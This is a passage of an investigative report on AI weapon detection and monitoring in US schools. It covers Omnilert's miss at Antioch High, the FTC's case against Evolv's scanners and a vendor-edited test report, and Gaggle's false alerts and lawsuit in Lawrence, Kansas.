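Experiments in other fields support Marlow's worry. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group dropped from 82% to about 46%.

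The green box on a ZeroEyes screen is a suggestion of this kind. A radiologist may expect the software to be right most of the time, but a gun reviewer knows that most boxes contain something harmless, which should make the reviewer less likely to defer to the software.

That knowledge may also lead reviewers to miss a real gun. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no". Neither experiment involved gun alerts, and the volunteers in the second had no software pointing to a suspect object, so the percentages do not carry over to a review center. But the experiments do suggest that reviewers can both pass on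 false alarms and dismiss real guns. A school will hear about the false alarms, but it may never learn that a reviewer dismissed a real gun if nobody fires it.

The people who receive the alerts can tire of them too. After the Florida lockdown, Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, a training organization, warned of "alarm fatigue". In SecurityInformed's *ZeroEyes*, a collection of company news, school security director Bryan Carper says that staff in a neighboring district with a different system got so many false positives that they ended up ignoring the alarms. His story is secondhand and helps sell ZeroEyes.

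### The missed gun

At 11:09 a.m. on January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria at Antioch High School. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded other students and then killed himself. Two police officers assigned to the school were elsewhere on campus and arrived after the shooting ended, according to Axios' *Two killed in shooting at Antioch High School, including the shooter* (2025).

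The district and the vendor explained the miss differently. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported that Sean Braisted, the district's spokesperson, told reporters the shooter had been too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible. Omnilert later told WPLN News, Nashville's public radio station, that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company concluded that its system "did not malfunction in any way" and that the gap came from the district's choice of cameras.

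If the camera filmed the shooter from too far away, the product had a limit that the buyer needed to understand. If the camera pointed elsewhere, no software could have found the gun, and the fault lay in the plan for covering the building. Footage from that camera would show which failure occurred. Omnilert notes that the same camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, so the equipment was working that day, but the officers may have been nearer to the camera or in front of it.

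Omnilert's reasoning also affects how to count missed guns. If the company can leave out guns that never come into a monitored view, the software's sensitivity becomes the share of guns flagged among those that a monitored camera films clearly. A school needs to know the share flagged among all guns on campus. Suppose that the software flags 90% of the guns it films clearly, that each gun appears in front of one camera, and that every camera is equally likely to be that one. If the software runs on a quarter of the cameras, the school's sensitivity is at most 22.5%, and lower if some guns stay hidden. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 90%.

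### What Nashville thought it was buying

The contract ran from March 2023 to November 2025 and had a ceiling of $1,050,487.80, according to a notice Omnilert posted. Braisted described the purchase at the time as a "brandished weapon detection feature" for more than 1,300 cameras across the district, with servers, software and a monitoring service in which people would review the alerts. That description is fairly careful, because a brandished weapon is one held in the open.

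Omnilert's announcement, made when the system was about to go live, was less careful. It said that "the district just got a whole lot safer" and that the product warns emergency teams before shots are fired. Fraser added that AI could cover a much larger area than metal detectors in school lobbies, but at Antioch the system covered only about one camera in four.

Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on May 1, 2026. Henin's lawyers allege that Omnilert marketed the system as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired", NewsChannel 5 reported. They also allege that after the shooting the company removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. The claim against the installer concerns how it set up, tested and maintained the system.

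In Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the lawyer Timothy Pastore suggests that the failure-to-warn claim may matter most. Even if its software worked as designed, Omnilert could lose on this claim if it did not properly tell the schools how much detection depended on camera placement, lighting and distance. The website changes may not help Henin much. Courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of liability, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

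### Seventeen seconds

The Metro Nashville Police Department found that the gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria. Fraser told CNN that Omnilert usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after it detects a weapon (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, 2025). On that schedule, even a perfectly placed camera might have produced an alert just as the shooting stopped.

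The district's director, Adrienne Battle, also told the school board that an alert "likely wouldn't have made a difference", because officers responded less than two minutes after the gunman drew the weapon, as The Tennessee Firefly's *Antioch High School students taking part in metal detection pilot program* reported. Battle had an interest in saying so, but the police timing supports the claim. An alert could have helped if the gunman had gone on to other rooms, because teachers would have had time to lock their doors.

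Omnilert believes the gun stayed hidden until the shooting. Marlow thinks this is the usual pattern, and told CNN that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting". That is an overstatement, because some attackers carry a gun openly before they fire.

### The case for the cameras

Braisted gave the example of The Covenant School, a private school about ten miles from Antioch, where an armed intruder killed six people in March 2023. Braisted said Omnilert would have raised an alert and improved the response in cases where an attacker comes from outside or walks the halls with the weapon in the open. Daniel Young, whose company Circadian Risk sells security assessments, also argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) that cameras should find people before they reach the door. If a gunman is in view for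 a minute before the first shot, and the alert takes between 5 and 20 seconds, police start out earlier and staff have 40 to 55 seconds to lock classrooms, which could keep the attacker out of them.

Most schools already have cameras, so the realistic alternative to detection software is footage that almost nobody watches live. "We don't have a bunch of people sitting in a room looking at monitors," Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, told SecurityInfoWatch. That footage mostly helps investigators after an incident. Adding the software costs little compared with hiring guards. Nashville's contract came to at most about $800 per camera over more than two and a half years, including servers and human review.

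Camera detection also intrudes less on students' privacy than some other tools do. ZeroEyes and Omnilert both look for guns without using face recognition or needing to know who a student is. But ZeroEyes keeps images of its detections to improve its AI, for a period the customer can set, so the company may store a picture of a student whom its software wrongly flagged. And once police arrive, they identify the student in person.

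The software does find real guns. ZeroEyes (2026) reported more than 1,000 verified alerts about confirmed guns since 2023, and ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* gives examples including an arrest in the city of Hobbs and a weapon on a school campus. Nashville's district said that its Omnilert system had detected guns before the Antioch shooting, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* (2025). There is little reason to doubt that these systems can recognize a gun in plain view, but it is harder to establish how often they do and what happens afterward.

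### Who counted the successes

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* lists more than 7 trillion analyzed video frames, 4,659 notifications to customers and over 160 apprehensions for the first ten months of 2026. That is one notification per 1.5 billion frames, but this rate is useless to a school because a camera pointed at an empty hallway adds millions of frames without testing anything. Customers received about 15 notifications a day in total, and roughly 3.4% of notifications ended in an apprehension.

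That 3.4% does not measure precision, because ZeroEyes now also looks for knives and intruders, and a notification about a real gun may not lead to an apprehension if the person has left or has a right to carry it. The company counts an apprehension when police or security staff locate and physically stop the person associated with an alert, even without an arrest or charge. By that definition, the handcuffing of Taki Allen at Kenwood would have counted as a successful outcome.

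A count of confirmed guns has a similar weakness, since some guns belong to people who are supposed to have them. Omnilert's alerts on the police at Antioch correctly detected real guns but protected nobody. To judge the benefit, a school would need to know how many of the 1,000 guns in ZeroEyes's count were carried by people who weren't allowed to have them there, and how many of those people the police reached before anyone was hurt.

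Below its 2026 figures, ZeroEyes writes, "We do not claim these outcomes mean a shooting was prevented." That is the right position, because nobody can tell from an arrest what the armed person would otherwise have done.

Independent evidence is thin. In 2023 the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a federal laboratory, reviewed ZeroEyes. According to Gizmodo, the evaluators complained that the company had provided no data on the system's accuracy, and doubted that it could work without high-quality images. Marc Zimmerman, who co-directs a firearm injury institute at the University of Michigan, told CNN in 2025 that the technology was too new for data on whether it prevents school shootings, but saw no reason for schools to refuse it if the cost was modest. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, calls such systems "unproven". Riedman is not a neutral source,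 because ZeroEyes employed him briefly in 2023 and then ended the job, but the company's own statement on prevention does not contradict his judgment.

The guns detected in Nashville schools since the Antioch shooting probably don't supply the missing evidence for camera detection. SecurityInfoWatch reported that after the shooting the district installed a "similar system" that had detected at least six guns by March 2026, and took this as support for AI detection with good positioning and coverage. Nashville did extend Omnilert to more cameras, but the new system it put in all its middle and high schools came from Evolv. Walk-through scanners at the entrances, which look for weapons that students have hidden, probably found the six guns.

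## Evolv's school scanners and the Federal Trade Commission's case

The walk-through scanners that Nashville bought after the Antioch shooting came from Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving schools about how well its main product, Evolv Express, finds hidden weapons. By then, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of the company's business, according to the FTC.

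### How Express works and what Evolv promised

Students walk through an Express gate without stopping. The gate uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects on their bodies or in their bags (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Software then compares each object with the "signatures" of known weapons. Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said the company had tens of thousands of signatures, covering "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

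Evolv charges extra for the comparison step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, put the price at about five times that of traditional metal detectors. In a passage that EFF quotes, the FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", partly because harmless metal objects also set off Express. That may go too far, since software that ignores most keys and phones would have some value. But a laptop or a ring binder can resemble a weapon in these measurements, and the software then can't reliably distinguish between them.

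The FTC alleged that Evolv made these false or unsupported claims about Express:

- It detects all weapons.
- It ignores harmless personal items, so people can leave them in their pockets and bags.
- It is faster and more accurate than a metal detector and raises fewer false alarms.
- It cuts labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The last claim depends on the second because someone has to search every student the gate flags. A school saves labor only if the gate lets nearly all harmless items through.

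Evolv had already softened its advertising. It promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" by November 2023, according to Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that monitors marketing claims. Schools that signed contracts in 2022 had read the earlier wording. Evolv said on its website that it would "deeply regret" it if past statements had confused anyone, and that no technology is 100% foolproof.

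### The Utica stabbing and the higher setting

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife through an Express scanner without setting it off, and the knife was used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity. The FTC alleged that this led to a 50% false-alarm rate. Gizmodo, citing the agency's court filing, reported that the rate had doubled, which implies it was about 25% before.

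The FTC's announcement does not define the 50%, but it is almost certainly the share of harmless entries that the scanner flagged. That reading fits the data from a Maryland district, described below, where Express flagged 23% of scans. If the 50% were instead the share of alerts that were false, the other half would have been real weapons, which no school has come close to reporting.

In Utica, raising the detector's sensitivity led to more false alarms. The table applies the false-alarm rates from before and after the change to a school where 1,000 students without weapons arrive each morning, assuming that each search takes one minute.

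| 1,000 harmless entries | Before (25%) | After (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students searched for nothing | 250 | 500 |
| Staff time on those searches | 4.2 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Searchers needed to finish in 30 minutes | 9 | 17 |
| Most that an alert can raise the odds of a weapon | 4 times | 2 times |

The last row follows from a standard formula, in which an alert multiplies the odds that a student has a weapon by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so at a 50% false-alarm rate an alert can at most double the odds. If one student in 1,000 carries a weapon, a flagged student's chance of having one is at most about one in 500. A guard choosing students by coin toss would search about as many students and find about half of the weapons.

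The higher setting could still have been the right choice. Suppose it raised sensitivity from 60% to 90% (invented figures, since Utica's are not known). With one weapon per 1,000 entries, the school would catch an extra 0.3 weapons for every 250 extra searches, or one more weapon for about 830 searches. At a minute per search, that is about 14 hours of staff time, which many principals would willingly spend to stop a stabbing. But at a 50% false-alarm rate, the school is paying a premium for a machine that only halves its bag searches. Searching every student would take only twice as long and would not depend on the scanner.

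Ferguson described the same problem in general terms. According to the allegations, Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. At higher settings that might have caught them, false alarms rose as high as 50%, which removed much of its advantage over older equipment. The FTC also cited an off-duty police officer's gun that a scanner missed and a student's lunchbox that set one off, Gizmodo reported.

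In 2023 Evolv added a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives. It told customers that Express would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to use conveyor belts and to take harmless items out of the line by hand. The FTC argued that this made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

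Evolv says that it has been open about these trade-offs, that higher sensitivity may slow down screening, and that schools can adjust the settings to their needs. It still maintains that Express can help reduce labor costs. Its staff may have been open with individual buyers, but the advertising that the FTC objected to promised the detection of the highest setting with the staffing of the lowest, a combination schools can't have.

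### Counts from schools and the subway

Few users of Express have published enough data to calculate an error rate. The best figures from a school system come from Dorchester County, Maryland. Cera and Koppelman obtained them through a public records request and reported them in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. An investment fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares at the time and stood to gain from good news about the company, but the figures are unfavorable to it.

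The table sets Dorchester's results beside those of Rockford, Illinois, and the New York City subway.

| | Dorchester County schools | Rockford high schools | New York subway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 7 months | August 2023–April 2024 | 30 days, 2024 |
| Scans | 145,460 | not published | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 33,392 | over 85,000, on laptops alone | 118 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | 23% | unknown | 4.3% |
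| Weapons found | 123 | 5 knives | 12 knives |
| Precision (share of alerts that were weapons) | 0.37% | below 0.01% | about 9% |

In Dorchester, staff found one weapon for every 272 alerts. The 123 weapons included guns and knives, but without a breakdown it isn't clear how many were dangerous and how many were pocketknives that students had forgotten. Even so, the district found nearly one weapon per school day. Teachers and students complained about alarms from laptops and large school supplies, but administrators defended the system, writing in one email that "doing nothing was NOT an option."

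Rockford spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. NBC Chicago reported that the scanners had found five knives and had repeatedly flagged laptops and other harmless devices. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* summarizes the same investigation and gives the figure of 85,000 laptop alarms. It doesn't name the district, but it also reports five knives. If all of the alarms came from Rockford, each school had about 100 a day. Most students now carry a school laptop, so a scanner that confuses laptops with weapons will flag many of the same students every morning, and staff could easily learn to wave them through.

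New York's subway pilot, in which police scanned riders at 20 stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024, produced a much lower false-alarm rate. But the police did not publish the setting they used, and subway riders may carry fewer laptops and binders than students do. Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that every turnstile would one day be able to detect a gun, CBS News reported. The results came out two months after the pilot ended, in a brief statement that followed several requests from reporters at City & State (2024).

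The scanners found no firearms and raised 118 false alarms, a result that the Legal Aid Society's *Statement on Mayor Adams' Failed Subway Gun Detection System Pilot* (2024) called "objectively a failure". The false alarms are a fair criticism, but the absence of guns shows little about whether Express can detect them. Even with no guns found in 2,749 scans, as many as about one in 900 scanned riders could be carrying a gun that Express would flag. Riders could also refuse the search, so anyone carrying a gun could have walked away. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* pointed out that police did not report how many people refused or how many officers the scanners needed. The officer count would have been the most useful figure for testing Evolv's labor claim.

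The subway precision of about 9% assumes that the 118 false alarms do not include the 12 knives. It is far higher than in schools because Express flagged fewer harmless riders and about one rider in 230 was found with a knife.

These records don't show how many weapons got through, so supporters of Express point to changes in schools over time. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents at secondary schools fell by 71% during a pilot. In nearby Prince William County, the number of knives and other non-firearm weapons found fell by 72% in the first year, and the scanners found no firearms. Cera and Koppelman present these figures as signs that the scanners work, and deterrence is a reasonable explanation. But the number of weapons found would also fall if students learned what the scanners miss. Comparing these schools with similar ones that had no scanners would help separate the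 scanners' effect from a general decline, and surprise hand searches would show whether weapons were still getting in.

In a survey of nearly 1,900 students, parents, staff and residents about Alexandria's pilot, 84% disagreed with the common objection that screening took too long. Half thought that the pilot had made schools safer, and 27% did not. Keeping the scanners was favored by 47% and opposed by 33%.

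### A test that Evolv paid for

Evolv's strongest evidence for its claims was a 2022 report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. The report gave Express a score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the result "third party validation" by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

NCS4 had tested Express in an exercise in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021, not in a laboratory. Outside evaluators scored how well it met a list of criteria. NCS4 then wrote a public report and a fuller private one. IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, obtained the private report through public records requests and shared it with BBC News. In that report, Express missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%) and scored 1.3 out of 3 for knives. It detected many types of guns every time, but some kinds of pistol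 only 92% of the time.

A test with 24 walk-throughs is too small to give a precise figure. If the walk-throughs were independent, the scanner's true sensitivity to such knives could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, and even 76% is far from detecting "all weapons".

The overall score hid this because it was an average over many features, some of them trivial. Express got full marks for showing its settings and for a red icon that appears when the connection fails, and such items counted as much as finding knives, according to IPVM. NCS4 also didn't test laptops, umbrellas or large drink containers, so the exercise gave schools almost no information about false alarms, the error they would see most often. An early draft warned that these items "will produce false alerts", but after Evolv's edits "will" became "may".

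Both the facts of the editing and how to describe it are in dispute. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the exercise, wrote the criteria and went through at least 14 drafts of the report. Two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. An Evolv employee used "track changes" to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons for NCS4, listed at $10,000 each.

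NCS4 replied that Evolv had made no direct edits, that track changes was only a way to collect feedback, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for a change to a score, but the emails show that the day before publication, its marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept the score.

NCS4's defense weakened Evolv's advertising more than it weakened IPVM's account. Its director, Stacey Hall, said that such exercises lack the controls needed for validation, and that the reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". If she was right, Evolv had no basis for calling the report a validation, even if nobody had edited it.

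In its second charge, the FTC alleged that Evolv had concealed its role in designing the exercise, its work with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and its sponsorship of the luncheons.

Evolv has a serious argument for secrecy, because a public list of the weapons a scanner misses would help people get past it. That argument justifies withholding the types of knife but not the overall detection rate, which would let a superintendent know that the scanner misses many knives without revealing to students which ones. Evolv offered the private report to prospective buyers who signed a confidentiality agreement, but a school had to know to ask for it.

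Evolv also had to correct a later claim about British testing. It changed the wording of a press release after discussions with the NPSA, a British government security agency, and told the BBC that an independent UK company had "tested and validated" Express using the agency's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, said it had carried out tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

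### The settlement

The FTC filed its complaint and the proposed settlement on November 26, 2024, after a 5–0 vote. A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement order on December 5. Evolv paid no fine and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) has two main parts. The first covers ten kinds of claim, including weapons detection, false-alarm rates, screening speed, labor costs, test results and the use of AI. Evolv can still make these claims if they are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence that they are true, although EFF wrote that it could no longer make them at all. The order defines reliable evidence as tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods that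 their profession accepts. Evolv would need such evidence before advertising a 70% labor saving again.

The second part let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice from Evolv. They had to have bought or contracted for Express between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023. The order excluded any school or district that met one of these conditions:

- It had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying.
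- It had bought 15 or more units.
- It had bought and deployed additional units more than 45 days after first using Express at a school.

These exclusions presumably rest on the idea that such buyers had seen the product at work and chosen it anyway. That makes sense for the claims about false alarms and staffing, because a month of bag searches would expose any exaggeration, but less sense for the claim about finding all weapons. Knives could pass through every day of a month-long pilot, and the school would learn of one only if someone used it or another student reported it.

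Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak both supported the complaint but disagreed about the cancellation right. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek injunctions against ongoing or future violations. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency can't use this section to recover money for past violations.

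Holyoak argued that the cancellation right broke that rule. The contracts ran for several years and had no cancellation clause, so Evolv could normally have collected all the remaining fees from a school that left early. In Holyoak's view, letting the school stop paying therefore amounted to a refund and rewrote the contract. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, gave the example of a car dealer who deceives a customer into buying an extended warranty, and doubted that the Supreme Court would let the FTC undo that sale and call it an injunction.

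Ferguson thought the order was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but within it. He reasoned that if Evolv had won contracts by deception, holding schools to them continued the deception, and an injunction could stop that. Rescission, the full legal cancellation of a contract, would also have required Evolv to return the money already paid. The order did not require this, so schools that had paid for two years of Express got no refund for those years.

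### After the settlement

About 8% of Evolv's customers qualified for the right to cancel, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Their contracts brought in about $3.9 million a year, roughly 4% of Evolv's recurring revenue as of June 2024.

Few schools seemed inclined to cancel their contracts. Within weeks, districts in Columbus, Ohio, Mobile County, Alabama, and Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said publicly that they were keeping the scanners. Jefferson County, Kentucky, which had them in all of its high schools and several middle schools, said the same, though it probably had too many units to qualify for cancellation. Lawrence Fernandez, the safety director of Madera Unified School District, told Cera and Koppelman that he had asked law enforcement professionals to carry "every weapon imaginable" through the gates, and that the test had worked. He said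 small knives could get through at lighter settings, and that Evolv had told him so. Most buyers don't run their own tests, as Madera did, but other districts cannot learn much from its test without a count of the attempts and misses.

In one week of November 2024, the scanners did flag guns that students were trying to bring into schools in Champaign, Illinois, in Pittsburgh and in Kentucky. The Pittsburgh school failed to confiscate the gun, and the published account doesn't explain why.

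In late 2024 Evolv lost its chief executive and chief financial officer after an accounting error of several million dollars. Its investors sued, alleging that it had overstated the effectiveness of Express and improperly counted revenue from unpaid trials. In August 2025 the two sides reached a $15 million settlement in principle, and in April 2026 the investors asked the court for preliminary approval, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. The settlement would return some money to investors who had relied on the company's claims, whereas the FTC's order at most let schools stop paying.

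### Kalamazoo, October 2026

On October 16, 2026, a student brought a loaded gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan, which had a weapon detection system at the entrance. Local coverage does not name the system's maker, so the case can't be counted for or against Evolv.

The student told police that the detector had gone off. *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm* (Symonds, 2026) and *Kalamazoo Public Schools* (Escalante and White, 2026) both reported that the district disputed this. Superintendent Darrin Slade said that he had watched the surveillance video and that the detector did not react when the bag holding the gun went through. His account would mean that the machine missed the gun, while the student's would mean that it worked and staff let the student in, as happened in Pittsburgh. Slade runs the district that hired the staff, but he had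 seen the video, and the student had reason to shift the blame.

The district increased the detector's sensitivity, as Utica had done four years earlier. It also announced that staff would search students whenever the detector went off (Arney, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools update screening procedures*). If staff were not already doing this after every alarm, many of the earlier alerts had been useless. The first change also makes the second harder to carry out, because a more sensitive detector will give staff more students to search.

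Searches can fail too. Slade told McNeill (2026, *KPS holds first meeting*) that a Kalamazoo Township police officer searched the student's bag after a tip about the gun and did not find it. Unless the student had already moved the gun, the officer missed it despite having the right bag and a specific reason to look in it.

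## Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas: student files, false alerts and a lawsuit

In August 2023 the school board in Lawrence, Kansas, agreed to pay about $162,000 over three years for Gaggle's account monitoring. The monitoring began that November and produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. In August 2025 nine current and former students sued to stop the scanning. Several of them had worked on student newspapers and kept asking for records, so the public knows more about Gaggle's use in Lawrence than in most other districts.

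### From a student's account to the principal

Gaggle follows the account as well as the machine. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a page for parents, explains that the scanning covers whatever a student does while logged in to a district account, even on a home computer. An email or file goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software scans the text and any pictures, videos, attachments and links. It looks for words such as "suicide", "bomb" or "gun", and for images that resemble nudity.
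2. A person reviews what the software flags and should discard the false alarms. Gaggle calls these reviewers "trained safety professionals". The students' lawsuit alleges that third-party contractors do the work, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025).
3. Gaggle assigns the item to one of three levels of seriousness.
4. Gaggle can block the item, so that an email never reaches its recipient or a file disappears from the student's storage.
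5. School administrators receive an alert for the two higher levels and decide what to do.

The table shows the three levels, with the definitions the district gave William Budington after he filed a public records request (Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). The counts for the first few weeks come from the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

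| Level | What it covers | What the school receives | Items, first few weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Minor offenses such as swearing | Nothing, though Gaggle stores the item | 220 |
| Questionable Content | Bullying, mentions of self-harm without an imminent threat, violent or sexual stories | A non-urgent alert | 179 |
| Possible Student Situation | Imminent danger, including suicide and violence | An immediate phone call, text and email | 9 |

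A violent short story written for English class therefore counts as Questionable Content under Gaggle's definition, and a reviewer who forwards it is following the rules. But the district told parents that such words in "student narrative writing" needed no further action. This mismatch probably caused some of the homework alerts in Lawrence, and better software would not fix it.

Other alerts came from missing context. One student wrote "I wanted to kill" in an email to her grandmother, and told the staff who questioned her that she meant a fly. Administrators questioned another who had written "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. The Crocs message seems to have included the explanation, so a reviewer who read all of it should have dismissed the alert. College essays are harder to judge because an applicant describing a past depression may use the same words as a student who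 is in danger that night. A stranger reading one document can't tell them apart, though a counselor who knows the student often can.

The software also cannot identify who agreed to the monitoring. Natasha Torkzaban, a student editor, set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The friend had written it on a personal Google account, and Gaggle scanned it because Torkzaban was logged in to a school one. In Best of SNO's *Fighting for our rights*, which reprints an April 2024 article from The Budget, the Lawrence High School newspaper, the student editors write that Gaggle also scans teachers' files if students edit them. The district's page says that Gaggle does not monitor personal accounts or teachers' accounts.

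### Twelve hundred alerts

Staff had expected alerts only on "rare occasions", board member G.R. Gordon-Ross told the Journal-World, but they received 188 in the first weeks, many outside school hours. Some went to mental health staff who had not been trained. On December 1, Free State High School locked down briefly over threatening language in a student's email account. Officials concluded that there had been no threat, and the district said its safety system had "worked as intended", the same defense the Florida superintendent later gave for the clarinet lockdown. Superintendent Anthony Lewis apologized to staff for the late-night alerts but said he believed some alerts had saved students' lives.

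The district compiled a report on alerts between November 2023 and September 2024, which shows that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Lurye also found that homework caused more than 200 false alarms, about one in six of all alerts. The Post counted about 800 nonissues and 18 incidents that the district reported to the police.

The resulting precision of about one-third counts any alert that officials took seriously as correct. Stricter definitions give much lower figures:

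| What counts as a correct alert | Alerts, of about 1,200 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that officials did not call a nonissue | about 400 | 33% |
| An urgent alert, if the share in the first weeks (9 of 188) held | about 57 | 5% |
| An incident that the district reported to the police | 18 | 1.5% |

The middle row is an estimate, but it is consistent with officials' statement that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The last row is close to Omnilert's figure in Baltimore County. Gaggle's alerts look much more precise than a gun detector's mainly because a school can usefully respond to a student's sadness or cruelty even when there is no emergency.

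Officials' judgments are imperfect, and the errors run in both directions. A student who meant what he wrote may tell the principal that he was joking, and the alert is then counted as a nonissue. The Post also found that some alerts outside the nonissue category ended with a teacher reprimanding a student for a choice of words, a minor result for software sold to prevent suicide. If 100 of the 400 "real" alerts were of that kind, precision would fall to 25%. If officials had wrongly dismissed 80 of the 800 nonissues, it would rise to 40%. These officials also worked for the district that had bought the software and was defending it in public. The two-thirds figure is still useful because they had reason to find the alerts worthwhile and dismissed most of them anyway.

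Gaggle raised false alerts on a tiny share of the items it scanned. Lewis told the student editors in March 2024 that Gaggle had reviewed more than 11 million student items in about its first four months. Even if it scanned nothing in the remaining six months, 800 false alerts would be fewer than one per 13,000 items. False alerts still outnumbered the other alerts two to one.

The district's best argument for Gaggle was a comparison with its old content filter, which it kept running alongside. Over the same weeks, Gaggle made 408 detections and the filter made 546,572. Spokesperson Julie Boyle said a large majority of the filter's detections were false. Staff couldn't read half a million keyword matches, so Gaggle did give the district something it could act on. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether Gaggle missed threats among the filter's matches.

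### The photography class

Days after the launch, administrators at Lawrence High called in almost an entire class of advanced photography students because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity, The Budget reported. A security guard brought in Opal Morris, then a junior. "It was very formal and very accusatory in the beginning," she told the Post. She explained that she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and the administrators let her go.

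The administrators could not see the flagged pictures. They asked students whether anything in their storage might look sensitive, and according to the lawsuit they made one student describe every image in her portfolio. Gaggle had already removed the flagged files, so the students compared their accounts with their own backups to find what was missing. Morris found that she had lost a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The student editors wrote that the clothes in the photographs would not even have violated the school's dress code. The school disciplined none of the students it called in that day, the lawsuit says, but they waited four months to get their images back.

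Hiding the images from school staff has a sensible purpose, since sharing sexual material involving a child would do further harm and might break the law. But it also meant that only people at Gaggle could have recognized the mistake immediately by looking at the picture. Either a reviewer there looked at girls in tank tops and approved the alert, or no reviewer looked. Schools that accept this arrangement depend entirely on the vendor's reviewers to check their most damaging accusations.

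Officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, but the district's page for parents answered "No" to the question of whether Gaggle censors student work.

### The student newspapers

Student journalists objected to the scanning itself, whether or not its alerts were right. The editors of The Budget kept their interview notes, transcripts and drafts on school accounts. Some of their sources had criticized teachers or principals and asked to stay anonymous. An alert could show those notes to the administrators they had criticized. Student newspapers also write about guns, drugs and suicide, so their most sensitive reporting is the most likely to contain the words Gaggle looks for. Shortly before the launch, The Budget had covered a suspected gun on campus.

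Kansas law gives the editors more protection than most students have. A state statute bars administrators from suppressing student publications for their content, with exceptions for material such as libel, and bars schools from punishing an adviser who refuses to censor. The editors argued that scanning their drafts violated this statute, the state's shield law for journalists and the First Amendment. An attorney for the Kansas Association of School Boards told them their arguments had no merit. In March 2024 the district offered to move them to Microsoft 365, which Gaggle did not scan in Lawrence. They refused because the move would have disrupted their work, and about a week later the district agreed to exempt them.

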